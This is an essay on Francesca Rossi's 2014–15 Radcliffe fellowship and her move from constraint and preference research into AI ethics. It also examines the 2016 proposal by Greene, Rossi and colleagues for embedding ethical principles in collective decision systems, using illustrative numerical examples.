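# Francesca Rossi's Radcliffe fellowship and her move into AI ethics, 2014–2015

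## Rossi's research before 2014 and the Radcliffe year

Francesca Rossi is an Italian computer scientist who spent most of her career on constraints and preferences, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) concerned with finding solutions that meet a set of conditions and working out which solution a person or group would like best. In the academic year 2014–15 she held a fellowship at the Radcliffe Institute for Advanced Study, which brings scholars and artists from many fields to Harvard University for a year. In October 2015 she joined IBM, where she later became the company's global leader for AI ethics. A good part of her research since then has dealt with machine ethics (research on making artificial agents act on moral principles) and value alignment (making an AI system's behaviour accord with human values). Rossi credits the change to her year at Radcliffe. This raises the historical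 question of how far she is right, and the technical question of whether the tools she already had can model ethics. The technical question is hard to understand without some knowledge of those tools.

Rossi was already well established in constraint programming when she arrived at Harvard. In her curriculum vitae of January 2016, Rossi (2016) lists a first degree from the University of Pisa in 1986, a stay at the research consortium MCC in Austin, Texas, and a Pisa doctorate in 1993 with the thesis "Constraints and Concurrency". She was an assistant professor at Pisa from 1992, moved to the University of Padova in 1998 and became a full professor there in 2001. She was president of the Association for Constraint Programming from 2003 to 2007 and co-edited the field's handbook in 2006. In August 2013 she became president of the trustees of the International Joint Conference on Artificial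 Intelligence (IJCAI), the main international conference body in AI.

### Constraints and preferences

In constraint programming, the programmer lists the things to decide, the values each can take and the conditions on their combinations. A general-purpose solver then searches for values that meet the conditions, so the programmer does not have to write out the steps to a solution. To build an exam timetable, for instance, the programmer gives every exam a set of possible time slots and adds the condition that no student may have two exams at once. That condition is a hard constraint, meaning that every acceptable solution must satisfy it. Hard constraints do not rank the acceptable timetables, and if they conflict, the solver finds no solution.

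Soft constraints deal with both problems, because a solution can satisfy them to different degrees. In *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems*, Greene, Rossi and colleagues (2016) give the example of a doctor who may prefer an action that deals reasonably well with all of a patient's problems to one that solves a single problem completely and ignores the others. To use invented numbers, suppose treatment A relieves each of a patient's two complaints to degree 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1, while treatment B relieves the first completely (1.0) and the second only a little (0.3). If a treatment's score is the lowest of its degrees, A wins by 0.6 to 0.3. If the score is the sum, B wins by 1.3 to 1.2. The degrees don't determine which rule is right, so the modeller has to choose.

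Another treatment, C, relieves both complaints to degree 0.9 but contains a drug to which the patient is allergic. A hard constraint against the drug rules out C, whatever its benefits. As Greene and colleagues point out, a hard constraint is a soft constraint with two levels of satisfaction. Here a treatment gets 1 if it is free of the drug and 0 if it contains it. C then scores 0 under the lowest-degree rule, so the prohibition needs no separate mechanism. The degrees can also be partially ordered, which makes some solutions incomparable, as when one is cheaper and the other safer.

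Most people can say that they prefer one thing to another, and that the preference depends on the circumstances, but they can rarely say by how much in numbers. CP-nets (conditional preference networks) represent this kind of knowledge as a compact graph. Each node is a feature of the outcome, and an arrow runs from one feature to another if the preference over the second depends on the value of the first. The standard example in Greene and colleagues is a driver who prefers driving slowly to driving fast if on a country road.

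To complete the net, suppose that the driver also prefers country roads to motorways, and prefers to go fast on a motorway. Together with the preference for going slowly on a country road, that makes three statements, each of which holds with everything else kept equal. They rank all four outcomes. A slow drive on a country road is best, followed by a fast drive on a country road, then a fast drive on a motorway, and finally a slow drive on a motorway.

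With four outcomes, a CP-net is hardly shorter than a full ranking, but the difference grows quickly as features are added. Twenty yes-or-no features make 1,048,576 possible outcomes, too many for anyone to rank. If each feature depends on at most two others, a CP-net needs no more than four statements per feature, or eighty in all. Finding the best outcome is easy as long as the arrows do not run in a circle. The computer starts with the features that depend on nothing, gives each its preferred value, and works down the arrows. Comparing two arbitrary outcomes can be much harder, because the computer may have to search for a chain of changes to single features that leads from the better outcome to the worse. Much of the research on CP-nets concerns which such questions a computer can answer quickly.

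### From one agent to several

Preference aggregation means combining several agents' preferences into one collective choice, for instance by a voting rule. A collective decision system is one in which several agents, human or artificial, reach a joint decision in this way.

The choice of rule also matters. Suppose seven colleagues are choosing a city to meet in. Three rank Athens first, then Berlin, then Cork. Two rank Berlin first, then Cork, then Athens. The last two rank Cork first, then Berlin, then Athens. If the city with the most first places wins, they go to Athens, with three votes. If each first place earns two points and each second place one, Berlin wins with nine points to six for each of the others. Under the first rule, the two who favour Cork have a reason to lie. If they claim Berlin is their first choice, it wins with four votes, and they get their second choice instead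 of their last. A classical theorem shows that, with three or more possible winners, every such rule either is open to this kind of misreporting or always picks the first choice of one particular voter.

Computational social choice uses the tools of computer science to study voting and other methods of collective decision-making. One of its topics, which Rossi lists among her own, is how computational difficulty can limit the practical effect of these impossibility results. If a computer would take far too long to find a lie that helps a voter, the voting rule may be safe enough in practice.

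However, researchers could not apply voting theory to AI unchanged. According to Greene and colleagues, an election usually has many voters and a handful of candidates, which the theory treats as having no internal structure. In AI, they write, there may be few agents and an enormous number of candidates, because each candidate is a combination of features. Preferences over one feature also often depend on another.

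Voting on each feature separately is not a good way around this, because it can produce an outcome that no voter wants. For example, three people buying a car together might have three optional extras to choose from. Each wants exactly two of them, and a different pair from the others, because all three would cost too much. If they vote on one extra at a time, each extra passes by two to one, and they end up with the fully loaded car that all of them thought too expensive. Voting on whole cars avoids this, but with twenty extras the ballot would have about a million lines. Compact models such as CP-nets are attractive partly because an agent can submit a small graph as its ballot.

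### The questions this research asked

*Preference Reasoning and Aggregation*, an undated abstract from Rossi's Padova period, describes what Rossi saw as the main challenges of the area: handling large sets of candidates with a combinatorial structure, choosing among formalisms that model preferences compactly, coping with indifference, incomparability and uncertainty, and "of course computational concerns". The applications she had in mind were sentiment analysis (extracting a collective opinion from masses of text such as tweets) and stable matching, in which the members of two groups rank each other and the system looks for pairings that will last. Her CV also lists the problem of reaching a good decision with missing information while asking people as little as possible about their preferences.

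These are all questions about how to represent preferences faithfully and combine them efficiently. None of them concerns whether the preferences or outcomes are morally acceptable.

Rossi's research still involved values. She described her work on aggregation as a study of "desirable normative properties", and a ban on dictatorship is a norm. But these norms govern how a rule treats the voters, not what the voters want. Suppose that the three owners of a delivery firm all prefer their vans to speed past a school. Any rule that respects unanimity, one of the most basic requirements in voting theory, has to return that outcome. The children's interests are not counted because the children are not among the agents. After the fellowship, Greene and colleagues wrote more generally that aggregating preferences alone "may lead to outcomes that do not follow any ethical principles", and proposed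 constraints as part of the remedy.

One of Rossi's projects does come close to ethics. Her CV lists a 128,000-euro grant at Padova, running from 2014 to 2016, for incorporating patients' preferences into kidney transplant protocols. Who receives an organ is plainly a moral question. But the project's title frames it in terms of preferences, so one can safely infer only that her methods had reached an area full of ethical problems before she took up ethics as a subject.

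### The fellowship

Harvard University's call for applications, *Radcliffe Institute Fellowship Program*, gives the fellowship year as early September 2014 to 31 May 2015. The program offered 50 places, open to all fields, with a stipend of up to $70,000, an office or studio and the use of Harvard's libraries. In Carnegie Council's *Can You Code Gut Feeling?* (2022), Rossi mistakenly put the start of her sabbatical in 2015. Her CV gives 2014–15, and a short biography, MIT Club of Northern California's *Francesca Rossi*, places her at Harvard on the fellowship before the start of an editorship due to begin in January 2015.

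Natural scientists and mathematicians had to apply with a project proposal by 1 November 2013, so Rossi presumably planned the year within a few months of taking over at IJCAI. It is harder to establish what she proposed, because Harvard Magazine's *Radcliffe Institute for Advanced Study names 2014-2015 fellows* (2014) gives project titles only for the 11 fellows who were Harvard faculty, and her CV lists a sabbatical without naming a project.

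The best evidence of what she was working on is a lecture she gave on 16 April 2015, in the eighth month of the fellowship. The abstract, in University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Colloquium Thursday* (2015), concerns probabilistic CP-nets, which represent uncertain preferences. The uncertainty may arise because a person is unsure or because members of a group disagree. If the driver in the earlier example prefers country roads with probability 0.9 and prefers going slowly on them with probability 0.8, and the two are independent, a slow drive on a country road is the best outcome with probability 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. Rossi's abstract covers how to answer such questions efficiently and how to learn the preferences. It does not mention ethics. This suggests that her old research programme was still running late in the year, but the evidence is limited because a talk to a computer science department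 would probably have been technical in any case.

At Radcliffe, Rossi was in new company. Cornell College's *Ben Miller ’86 selected as 2014–2015 Radcliffe Institute Fellow* (2014), a notice about another fellow that year, describes people pursuing individual projects in a multidisciplinary community and sharing their ideas through presentations, lectures, concerts and exhibitions. Miller was writing a book about the urban Midwest. The fellows from Harvard included a philosopher of mind, a psychologist studying the origins of human cooperation, a scholar of human rights and a law professor working on capital punishment.

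Rossi recalled in the Carnegie Council interview that the Institute would "force these fellows to work together", which she was not used to, and she has credited the other fellows' questions with turning her towards the social effects of AI. "Force" may be a little strong for a programme of individual projects, but the Harvard Radcliffe Institute's current rules do bring fellows together regularly. Under these rules, which are for 2027–28 and may differ from those of her year, fellows have group lunches two days a week, present work in progress to the cohort or the public, and need permission to be away for more than two weeks during term.

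Rossi also remembered being the only computer scientist among the 50 fellows. Harvard Magazine's list of 11 fellows includes no computer scientists, although it includes an applied mathematician and a mathematician who works on computational number theory. Miller was a writer, and Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *Mahadevan selected as Radcliffe Fellow* describes another fellow, an ocean scientist. Rossi's recollection is consistent with these 13 of the other 49 fellows, but it is not confirmed for the whole class.

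The Radcliffe class of 2015–16, the year after Rossi's fellowship, included Philip Klein, a computer scientist at Brown University, and Shivani Agarwal. Polhemus (2015) announced Klein's selection in May 2015 in *Philip Klein Wins Radcliffe Institute Fellowship*. Agarwal's lecture "Computers and Choice", which Episalla covered in *Radcliffe Fellow’s Research Makes Hard Choices Easy*, dealt with how computers can help people choose when there is too much data to go through.

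## Why she moved into AI ethics: her explanations and the dated record

Rossi has said in several interviews, with little variation, that she moved into AI ethics because the other Radcliffe fellows asked her questions that computer scientists did not ask. Documents from 2013 to 2015 fit much of this account. But they also show that she encountered AI's ethical problems professionally before she reached Harvard, and they suggest that during the fellowship she encountered them outside the Institute as well as inside it.

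### Three possible causes

Rossi gave her fullest account in the Carnegie Council interview. She recalled that the other fellows "did not care about my latest theorem, experiment, or result" and wanted to know how AI would affect the way people live and work. She said that until then she had mostly been advancing AI's capabilities and had not asked herself many questions about society. She called the sabbatical "a pivotal moment" on ACM ByteCast (2024), a podcast of the Association for Computing Machinery. She also remembered that the fellows had to translate between their fields' vocabularies before they could work together.

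This is plausible, because researchers tend to work on the questions their peers reward. A referee of a paper on CP-nets wants to know whether the algorithm is correct and fast, while a historian at lunch is more likely to ask who will use it, and on whom. If Rossi's audience changed in September 2014 and her questions changed within the year, the new audience may well have led to the new questions.

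Rossi told the Carnegie Council that many other people started thinking about these issues in the same year. She called this "a coincidence", but it points to another cause for her move. She is right about the date. *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* (Grosz and Stone, 2018) reports that Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on AI, a periodic assessment of the field and its influence on society, began in December 2014. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's largest membership society, included a workshop on AI and ethics in its 2015 program (AAAI, 2015). On 26 January 2015, *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, by the society's president and a former president (Dietterich and Horvitz, 2015), brought the subject to a wider audience of computing researchers.

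Public alarm was part of the reason. In *Who Speaks for AI?* (Eaton, Dietterich and colleagues, 2015), a collection of short statements by leading researchers, Michael Wooldridge of Oxford wrote that prominent public figures were describing AI as an imminent risk to humanity's existence. He did not share the fear, but he thought that AI's professional societies had a duty to respond and called their silence "deafening". On this explanation, Rossi moved into AI ethics because her field was changing. In the same months, Tom Dietterich, a machine learning researcher at Oregon State University who specialised in ecological applications, was speaking publicly about AI's risks in his role as president of AAAI. Rossi was president of IJCAI, a position she would have held even if she had spent the year in Padova.

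A third explanation is that Rossi's existing methods suited the new subject. This is an inference from her papers; she does not offer it in her interviews. A moral prohibition is much like a hard constraint, a judgement that one act is better than another in certain circumstances resembles a conditional preference, and a group whose members hold different values poses a problem of preference aggregation. Someone with Rossi's training could therefore start work on machine ethics without first learning a new method. Her CV gives the title of her first funded project on the subject as "Safety constraints and ethical principles in collective decision making systems", which combines ethics with two of her earlier topics, constraints and collective decision making.

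However, the resemblance existed long before she moved into ethics. Rossi co-edited a journal issue on soft constraints in January 2003 and published a book on preferences with two colleagues in 2011. If the tools alone had been enough to lead her to ethics, she could have made the move a decade earlier. Her earlier work may explain what kind of ethics research she did and how quickly she could begin, but not why she began when she did.

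### Ethics on the agenda before Harvard

In August 2013, the IJCAI conference in Beijing included a panel on what would happen if AI research succeeded. One of the speakers, Bryson (2013), described the topic as AI ethics in *IJCAI 2013 Panel*, although Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who organised and chaired the session, resisted that label. The participants argued about whether humanity ever really faces existential threats. During questions, they also discussed the difference between "is" and "ought", and whether choosing a future can be separated from doing science. The panel met on a Friday afternoon after the last contributed talks, and some of the speakers wondered whether anyone would come, but the hall was full, fuller than for many of the plenary sessions.

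Rossi was programme chair of that conference, so she very probably knew about the panel. Bryson does not mention her, and Rossi may not have attended the panel.

Six months later, on 24 and 25 February 2014, Rossi and Manuela Veloso, then AAAI's president, brought about 50 researchers to New York to discuss the future of AI. In their report for AI Matters (2014), a newsletter for AI researchers, they listed four themes for the meeting. One theme, societal impact, included outreach, funding strategies and "Ethical issues in AI". The participants wanted to explore creating a new organisation to link the branches of AI, and they thought it might offer researchers guidelines for behaviour on ethical issues. A committee began work on a proposal.

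So the other Radcliffe fellows did not introduce Rossi to the idea that AI raises ethical problems. This does little to undermine her account, because she claims only that she had not been asking herself *many* such questions. Ethics was one item under one of four themes, next to funding strategies. Guidelines for researchers are also a matter of professional conduct, which is quite different from research on how a machine could act on a moral principle. The president of an association can easily chair a discussion of ethics without considering it her own subject.

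### The first months of the fellowship

The short biography of Rossi on the MIT Club of Northern California's website, from the autumn of 2014, lists her interests as constraint reasoning, preferences, multi-agent systems, computational social choice and AI. Rossi, or whoever updated her biographies, seems to have reused this list, so it may not reliably show her interests just before she moved into AI ethics. Almost the same words appear in *AI Matters* in August 2014 and in the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015), the booklet of participants for a conference in Puerto Rico from 2 to 5 January 2015.

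The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks, was deeply involved in the new debate about AI. Rossi took part in its conference, so she had presumably taken some interest in that debate, but the biography shows no sign of it. Her CV of January 2016 still omits ethics from her research interests, although it lists her place on the institute's scientific advisory board and the project on ethical principles. Her descriptions of her interests lagged behind her activities, by a year or so in this case, so the omission in autumn 2014 is weak evidence that she was not yet interested.

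An open letter of January 2015 is better evidence. AI Magazine later printed it as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). Its signatories recommended more research on making AI systems "do what we want them to do", and wrote that this research had to be interdisciplinary, drawing on economics, law and philosophy as well as computer science. Nearly 7,000 people signed before the magazine went to press. Rossi was the fifth, after Russell, Dietterich, Horvitz and Bart Selman and just before the founders of the AI company DeepMind. She signed as a professor at "Padova & Harvard", as president of IJCAI, and as co-chair of AAAI's committee on the impact of AI and ethical issues.

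Rossi was helping to run a committee on AI ethics about four months into the fellowship. It is unclear exactly when AAAI created it. In December 2015 she and Dietterich both described it as recently formed. Her August 2014 biography does not mention it, but her biographies changed so slowly that this is weak evidence. A date in the second half of 2014 would fit the evidence, but an earlier one is possible. The AAAI committee was separate from the one that came out of the New York meeting, which dealt with the proposed umbrella organisation.

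If AAAI appointed Rossi in July 2014, the other Radcliffe fellows had no influence on her decision to accept. By December, they had been asking her questions for three months, which might have made her readier to say yes. She was an obvious candidate on either date because she was president of IJCAI and was elected to AAAI's council in 2013.

Her idea of the committee's job was ambitious. Dietterich wanted it to write papers that fairly presented the full range of positions on disputed issues, such as AI in military systems. In the collection by Eaton and colleagues, Rossi wrote that it should also propose policies and positions for AAAI's executive council to adopt, and that AI associations should consult their members and then make statements about the responsible use of AI. But she devoted most of her contribution to the fragmentation of AI into separate conferences and societies, which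 had been the main business in New York. Her early public work on ethics therefore looks like part of her work as an organiser of the field, which favours the timing explanation, at least for the committee.

Rossi could also meet people from other disciplines outside Radcliffe. The Puerto Rico conference booklet lists philosophers, economists, lawyers and physicists, as well as the Harvard moral psychologist Joshua Greene, who soon became her collaborator. In the Future of Life Institute's *Francesca Rossi Interview* (2017), she was asked for the highlights of another conference and praised its "very diverse mix of people" and the presence of experts who were "not just AI people". This is close to what she later said about Radcliffe and suggests that she already valued such company within two years of the fellowship, but she could have learned to value it at Radcliffe or in Puerto Rico.

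The fellowship may have helped simply by bringing Rossi to Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the Future of Life Institute was also based. The institute's founders included a physicist at MIT and a doctoral student at Harvard, and Rossi told ACM ByteCast that she joined its advisory board during her sabbatical. She does not credit the location, and the institute might have wanted the president of IJCAI wherever she lived. But it is easier to involve a visiting professor nearby in a new organisation than one in Padova. If that is how it happened, "coincidence" is not quite the right word, because Radcliffe would have brought her to one of the places where the new debate was under way.

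### The newspaper panel and the move to IBM

In the spring of 2015 the Wall Street Journal assembled a panel to discuss how realistic and urgent the fears about AI were. Siegel (2015) reposted the panel's introduction on 12 May in *Does artificial intelligence pose a threat?* Rossi joined Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of the Future of Life Institute, and Guruduth Banavar, the vice president for cognitive computing at IBM's Thomas J. Watson Research Center. Both men had also signed the open letter. The newspaper identified Rossi by her positions at Padova, Radcliffe and IJCAI.

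Five months later she joined the Watson center, and the panel seems to have influenced that decision. In the show notes to an episode of STEM-Talk, the podcast of the Florida research institute IHMC, the interviewer Brent Venable asks Rossi how the article played a role in her decision to move to the United States. Venable had been Rossi's student at Padova and had written the 2011 book on preferences with her, so the premise is probably correct, but the question doesn't show how large the role was. The panel may have introduced Rossi to Banavar, or it may have given them a reason to talk if they already knew of each other.

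She told the Carnegie Council that she made the move to have practical influence. At a company with a strong research laboratory, she could keep publishing and also affect how people used AI, which she thought academia did not offer. By 2022 she had a good deal of this influence as co-chair of IBM's AI ethics board, which reviewed risky products before IBM supplied them to clients. The board could approve a product, add restrictions on its use to the contract, or refuse to deliver it.

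None of that was in place when she joined IBM in October 2015. Her CV lists her post as research scientist, and she told ACM ByteCast that after she arrived she started a discussion group on ethics, which later became the first version of the board. She may well have joined IBM hoping to influence practice, but after several years on the board it would be natural to remember that hope as more definite than it had been. The move was also less final at first than her later accounts suggest. She told the podcast that she had gone to IBM instead of returning to her professorship, but in January 2016 she was still a tenured professor at Padova, on leave.

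According to an undated profile by The Female Quotient, Rossi credits the sabbatical with her decision to leave academia. The sabbatical might have changed what she wanted from a job, but it does not explain her choice of employer. She could presumably have pursued machine ethics in Padova with the outside funding she had won. The panel and the prospect of practical influence explain her choice of IBM more specifically than contact with other scholars does.

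### What she wrote at the time

On 5 November 2015, about a month after the move, the Washington Post published an article by Rossi (2015), *How do you teach a machine to be moral?* She argued that artificial agents should follow safety constraints as well as moral values and ethical principles suited to their setting. An agent pursuing a goal should not violate those principles, either openly or through negligence by taking risky actions. She wrote that people would find it easier to trust machines that behaved as ethically as humans do, and that shared principles would help machines explain their behaviour in terms people understand.

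In her main example, an artificial agent joins a room of physicians who are trying to choose a treatment for a difficult case. It has read everything written about the patient's disease and similar cases, so it can help them compare the options. Rossi argued that the physicians could trust it only if it shared their values, including concern for the patient's well-being as well as the cure. She also expected shared values to make "consensus and compromise" easier when people and machines have to decide together.

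This is a collective decision system, the kind she had studied for years, with a moral requirement added. It is also a narrower subject than the one she remembers from Radcliffe. She recalls the other fellows asking what AI would do to society, which could have led her to study unemployment, privacy or the law. She chose instead to work on what an artificial agent must respect when it makes a decision. Her technical background explains that choice better than the fellows' questions do, but it doesn't explain why she wanted psychologists and philosophers on her team. Conn (2015), in *From the WP*, a notice for the Future of Life Institute, emphasises that Rossi's article described such a team. That sounds more like someone who had recently learned to work with people outside her field, at Radcliffe or elsewhere.

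### How much weight the interviews can bear

All the accounts that credit Radcliffe originate with Rossi herself, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among several witnesses. In a profile IBM published five years after the fellowship (IBM, 2020), Rossi says that her interactions at the Institute "motivated my thinking about ethical questions in artificial intelligence". The profile celebrated her appointment as an IBM Fellow, and IBM had an interest in presenting the head of its ethics work as a scientist changed by the humanities. The story goes straight from Radcliffe to IBM, without mentioning the AAAI committee, the open letter or the newspaper panel.

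The Carnegie Council interview deserves more weight because Rossi volunteered there that many others had made the same move that year, which makes her own story less tidy. Even so, an interviewer who asks about a career invites the guest to name a turning point, and a year at Harvard makes a better one than an appointment to a committee. The documents from 2014 and 2015 have the opposite bias, since they record offices, signatures and grants but not conversations over lunch. If the other fellows did change her mind, those documents might look much as they do now.

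Her application to Radcliffe would be the most useful evidence. If she proposed to work on ethics, her interest predated the fellowship and may have been why she applied. If she proposed to work only on preferences, the case that the other fellows influenced her is stronger. The date of her appointment to the AAAI committee would show whether they could have influenced that appointment. The Future of Life Institute's invitations might show whether it approached her because she was president of IJCAI or because someone in Cambridge had heard that she was interested. A fellow from her year who remembered a particular conversation about AI would be the first witness other than Rossi.

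Showing that Rossi's move grew out of her technical work would require different evidence, such as notes in which she compared moral rules with constraints before she had any outside reason to think about ethics. Her peers' later work would also help. Dietterich and Wooldridge held similar offices and took part in the same public debate. If they and others like them also redirected their research towards machine ethics, Rossi would probably have done so without Radcliffe. If they kept ethics to committees and opinion pieces while she made it a research subject, the fellowship is more likely to have caused the difference, although her background in constraints and preferences could also explain it.

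## The project with a moral psychologist and a philosopher

Rossi began research on machine ethics with a grant from the Future of Life Institute. The institute recommended $275,000, according to *AI Researcher Francesca Rossi* (Kumar, 2016). The project ran from 2015 to 2018 and had five partners.

Two of Rossi's four partners worked mainly outside computer science. Joshua Greene, a psychologist at Harvard, studies how people make moral judgements, partly by scanning their brains. He also trained as a philosopher, and his CV lists a Princeton doctorate on the foundations of ethics (Greene 2023). John Tasioulas, then at King's College London, is a philosopher of law and human rights. The other two partners were Brent Venable, Rossi's former student, who worked on preferences and constraints at Tulane University and the Florida institute IHMC, and Brian Williams of MIT, who worked on space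 robotics and on scheduling when the outcome of an action is uncertain.

According to Greene's CV, Harvard's share of the money was $28,494, about a tenth of the recommended total. *Safety Constraints and Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Making Systems*, a set of slides by Rossi named after the project, also lists a postdoctoral researcher at Padova, a doctoral student in law at King's and three undergraduates at Tulane.

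### How the team came together

It is unclear how Rossi met Greene and Tasioulas. Greene was not a Radcliffe fellow that year. Harvard Magazine does not list him among the 11 Harvard professors who were, and his CV mentions no Radcliffe fellowship. He and Rossi may have met at the Puerto Rico conference in January 2015, since both appear in its booklet, or at Harvard, where both were working. The fellowship may have helped her meet Greene only by bringing her to Harvard.

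Tasioulas has been a Radcliffe fellow, but the year is uncertain. If he was there in 2014–15, the project would be the best evidence for Rossi's own account, because she would have begun collaborating with someone she met at the Institute within months. University of Oxford's *John Tasioulas* dates his move from University College London to King's, where he became director of a research centre, to 2014. A new director might not want to leave for Massachusetts immediately, but universities sometimes let a new professor take up a fellowship first. A full list of the 2014–15 fellows would settle this.

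### The 2016 paper

The partners set out their plan in *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems*, a five-page paper for the AAAI conference in Phoenix in February 2016. It is a research proposal with no experiments, working system or theorems, and its abstract repeats much of the funder's published project summary.

Wright (2016) reports in *Great Innovative Idea* that the paper was still one of the winners in the conference's Blue Sky Ideas track. The sponsor was the Computing Community Consortium, which encourages computing researchers to debate ambitious, long-range problems. The award therefore recognised a promising idea, but it is little evidence that the idea works.

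If the collective decision system only aggregated preferences, the van owners in the earlier example could speed past the school, so Greene and colleagues want to add ethical principles to it. They also want each agent to represent those principles and reason about them itself, because otherwise it could not explain its behaviour to others.

### Three moral theories and a shared difficulty

Greene and colleagues consider the three main schools of Western moral philosophy as sources of principles for the agents and find a weakness in each. An invented case shows how the schools differ. A patient asks her care robot whether her test results are bad. They are, but her family has asked the robot not to tell her until the doctor arrives.

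Deontology treats morality as a system of rights and duties. A deontological robot might follow the rule "don't lie" and tell the patient the news. Rules like this are fairly easy to implement, but they can be rigid. A consequentialist robot would do whatever has the best overall results, so it would have to estimate effects such as how the news would affect the patient now and how she would feel later if she discovered the deception. The calculation is complex and may go wrong. In virtue ethics, good behaviour comes from a trained character, and a robot of this kind would respond as an honest and kind nurse would. But it would need a great deal of training, nobody knows what standard to train it to, and its reasons would be hard to inspect.

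Greene and colleagues think all three theories share a deeper problem, because full versions of each seem to require something like general intelligence. A rule such as "don't lie" does not specify any movements or words, so the robot has to work out whether telling the patient that the doctor will explain everything is a lie, an evasion or a kindness. A consequentialist robot has to represent the actions open to it, and a virtuous one has to notice which features of the situation matter. Greene's research supports this view, because human moral judgement relies on brain systems for imagery, value, self-control and meaning that also serve many other purposes.

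This seriously limits what Rossi's tools can do alone. A constraint solver can reject every plan in which the robot lies, but only after something has labelled which plans involve lying. In 2016 that labelling was a long way off for most everyday situations. Language models can now do much of it from a description, which makes the proposal more practical, although the solver will still accept a forbidden plan if the label is wrong.

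### Competing responses in the brain

As a possible way forward, Greene and colleagues look at how people handle a conflict between rules and consequences. In their example, a well-known thought experiment, pushing someone off a footbridge would break the rule against killing but save five other people. Most people feel some conflict and decide against pushing.

According to the paper, the response against pushing depends on the amygdala, which registers emotional importance, while applying the principle of saving the most lives depends on the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region involved in deliberate reasoning. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex then takes part in judging which response to trust. Greene and colleagues suggest that this last step can be seen as a kind of wisdom, which gives their model a place for virtue as well as for rules and consequences.

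A machine could copy this arrangement. It would begin with simple rules about actions and rough cost-benefit calculations, then gradually learn more complex rules or learn when its calculations were reliable. The levels could also be spread across several agents, some applying rules and others estimating costs and benefits, with the system weighing their answers. Because the simple rules and calculations exclude many responses at the start, the machine would need neither an impossibly large calculation nor a lifetime of moral education.

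It is hard to see how the machine would learn which response to trust. It needs examples of correct decisions, and someone has to decide what makes them correct. Greene and colleagues criticize virtue ethics for lacking such a standard, but they do not provide one here. Studying the brain would not provide one either. If most people refuse to push the man, we learn how their judgement works, but they might be wrong. Greene and colleagues offer the model as "just one example strategy", which seems about right.

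### Rules that misfire or do not apply

The paper does not attribute its sections to individual authors, but the discussion of law and Aristotle is probably Tasioulas's main contribution, since it fits his field. This discussion is about how much of morality could be written down as rules, such as keeping promises and helping those in need. The existence of law suggests that a good deal of it could. But even a good set of rules will sometimes produce an unacceptable result or fail to cover the case at hand.

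Suppose the care robot has a rule against entering the patient's bedroom without permission. One night the patient falls and cannot answer. If the robot follows the rule, she stays on the floor. On another day a visitor asks it to delete a sound recording from the previous evening, and none of its rules mentions recordings.

Aristotle's answer to such cases was equity, the virtue that allows a judge to correct a law when it gives the wrong result or to fill a gap in one. The judge still normally follows the law. Greene and colleagues want to clarify how rules and judgement fit together in equity before asking how to build it into a machine.

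Constraints can reproduce some of what equity does. In the fall example, privacy conflicts with helping someone in need, so a designer who foresees the conflict can give help the higher priority in an emergency. The recording example is harder because there are no relevant rules to put in order. A rule can also misfire without breaking any other, since an unacceptable result is, according to the paper, "often but not always" a violation of another rule. Equity is most useful for problems the designer has not foreseen, where a fixed list of priorities helps least.

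### Constraints, priorities and risk

In the technical proposal, hard constraints would express the basic ethical laws. Prioritised constraints, which may depend on the context, would express the rest of common-sense morality, and a "conflict resolution engine" would deal with clashes. Some constraints would be soft, so that the system could override them if a bad action led to a better result overall.

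Uncertainty complicates even the basic laws. A delivery van cannot guarantee that it will never hit anyone, so a hard constraint requiring certainty would prevent it from driving at all. Greene and colleagues therefore propose chance constraints, which limit the probability of violating a law. They mention space missions, where planners already arrange activities to be robust against malfunctions, and the approach is close to Williams's work on scheduling.

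Suppose, using invented figures, that the limit is a 0.001 probability of an accident. A fast route has a 0.003 chance of an accident and a slower one has a 0.0005 chance. The system rules out the fast route, however much time it would save. But if the van makes ten independent trips on the slower route, the chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.9995¹⁰, or about 0.005, which exceeds the limit over the day even though each trip is within it. Mathematical methods can enforce either kind of limit, but the designer has to decide how much risk is acceptable and over what period to measure it.

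### Could ethics be one more voter?

Greene and colleagues ask whether a group could treat ethical principles "just like the preferences of another dummy agent", that is, as an extra voter. This would be convenient for Rossi because preference aggregation could then handle ethics with hardly any changes.

A constructed example shows why adding an ethics voter might not be enough. Five agents vote four to one for option A, which breaks an ethical rule, over option B. The ethics voter votes for B, but A still wins four to two. A single extra vote can create or break a tie, but it can never overturn a majority.

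With a hard constraint, the system removes A before anyone votes, and B wins. A soft constraint instead takes votes away from an option that breaks the rule. If A loses two votes, it still wins by two to one. If it loses four, B wins by one to zero.

| Treatment of the rule | Score for A | Score for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ethics | 4 | 1 | A |
| One ethics voter | 4 | 2 | A |
| Soft constraint, penalty of 2 | 2 | 1 | A |
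| Soft constraint, penalty of 4 | 0 | 1 | B |
| Hard constraint | removed | 1 | B |

The designer could also give the ethics voter more votes. A leads by three, so B wins if the ethics voter has more than three votes or if the soft constraint's penalty is more than three, which makes the two methods equivalent in this example. The effect of both depends on the size of the group. If a hundred agents split 80 to 20 in favour of A, a penalty of four makes no difference, and it is hard to see why a wrong should become more acceptable because more people want it. A hard constraint avoids this problem, but it leaves the group with nothing to choose if every option breaks some rule.

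Greene and colleagues do not answer their own question outright, but their proposal points away from an ordinary extra voter. They want to replace preference aggregation with a "fusion" of constraints, values, ethics and preferences in which preferences "do not override ethical principles", whereas an ordinary voter can be outvoted. They do not define the fusion operation, which is the central part of their plan.

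Tasioulas's later views suggest a more basic objection to the extra voter. The University of Oxford's *Embedding philosophy in the ethics of AI* reports that he considers the utilitarianism common among AI researchers "crude", because it focuses on satisfying preferences and neglects ideas such as human dignity. If he is right, giving dignity more votes would still misrepresent it, because enough convenience could still outweigh it.

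Rossi had already worked on a simpler form of the problem. The 2016 paper cites an article on combining CP-nets when some outcomes are infeasible, which she and three colleagues published at a conference in Lyon in September 2014. They must have written most of it before the fellowship began. If the infeasible outcomes are treated as forbidden, the problem is much like the hard-constraint version of the vote. This supports the view that her existing research shaped her work in ethics. Greene and colleagues warn, though, that ethical principles will be "much more complex than just a set of constraints".

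### Inflexible rules

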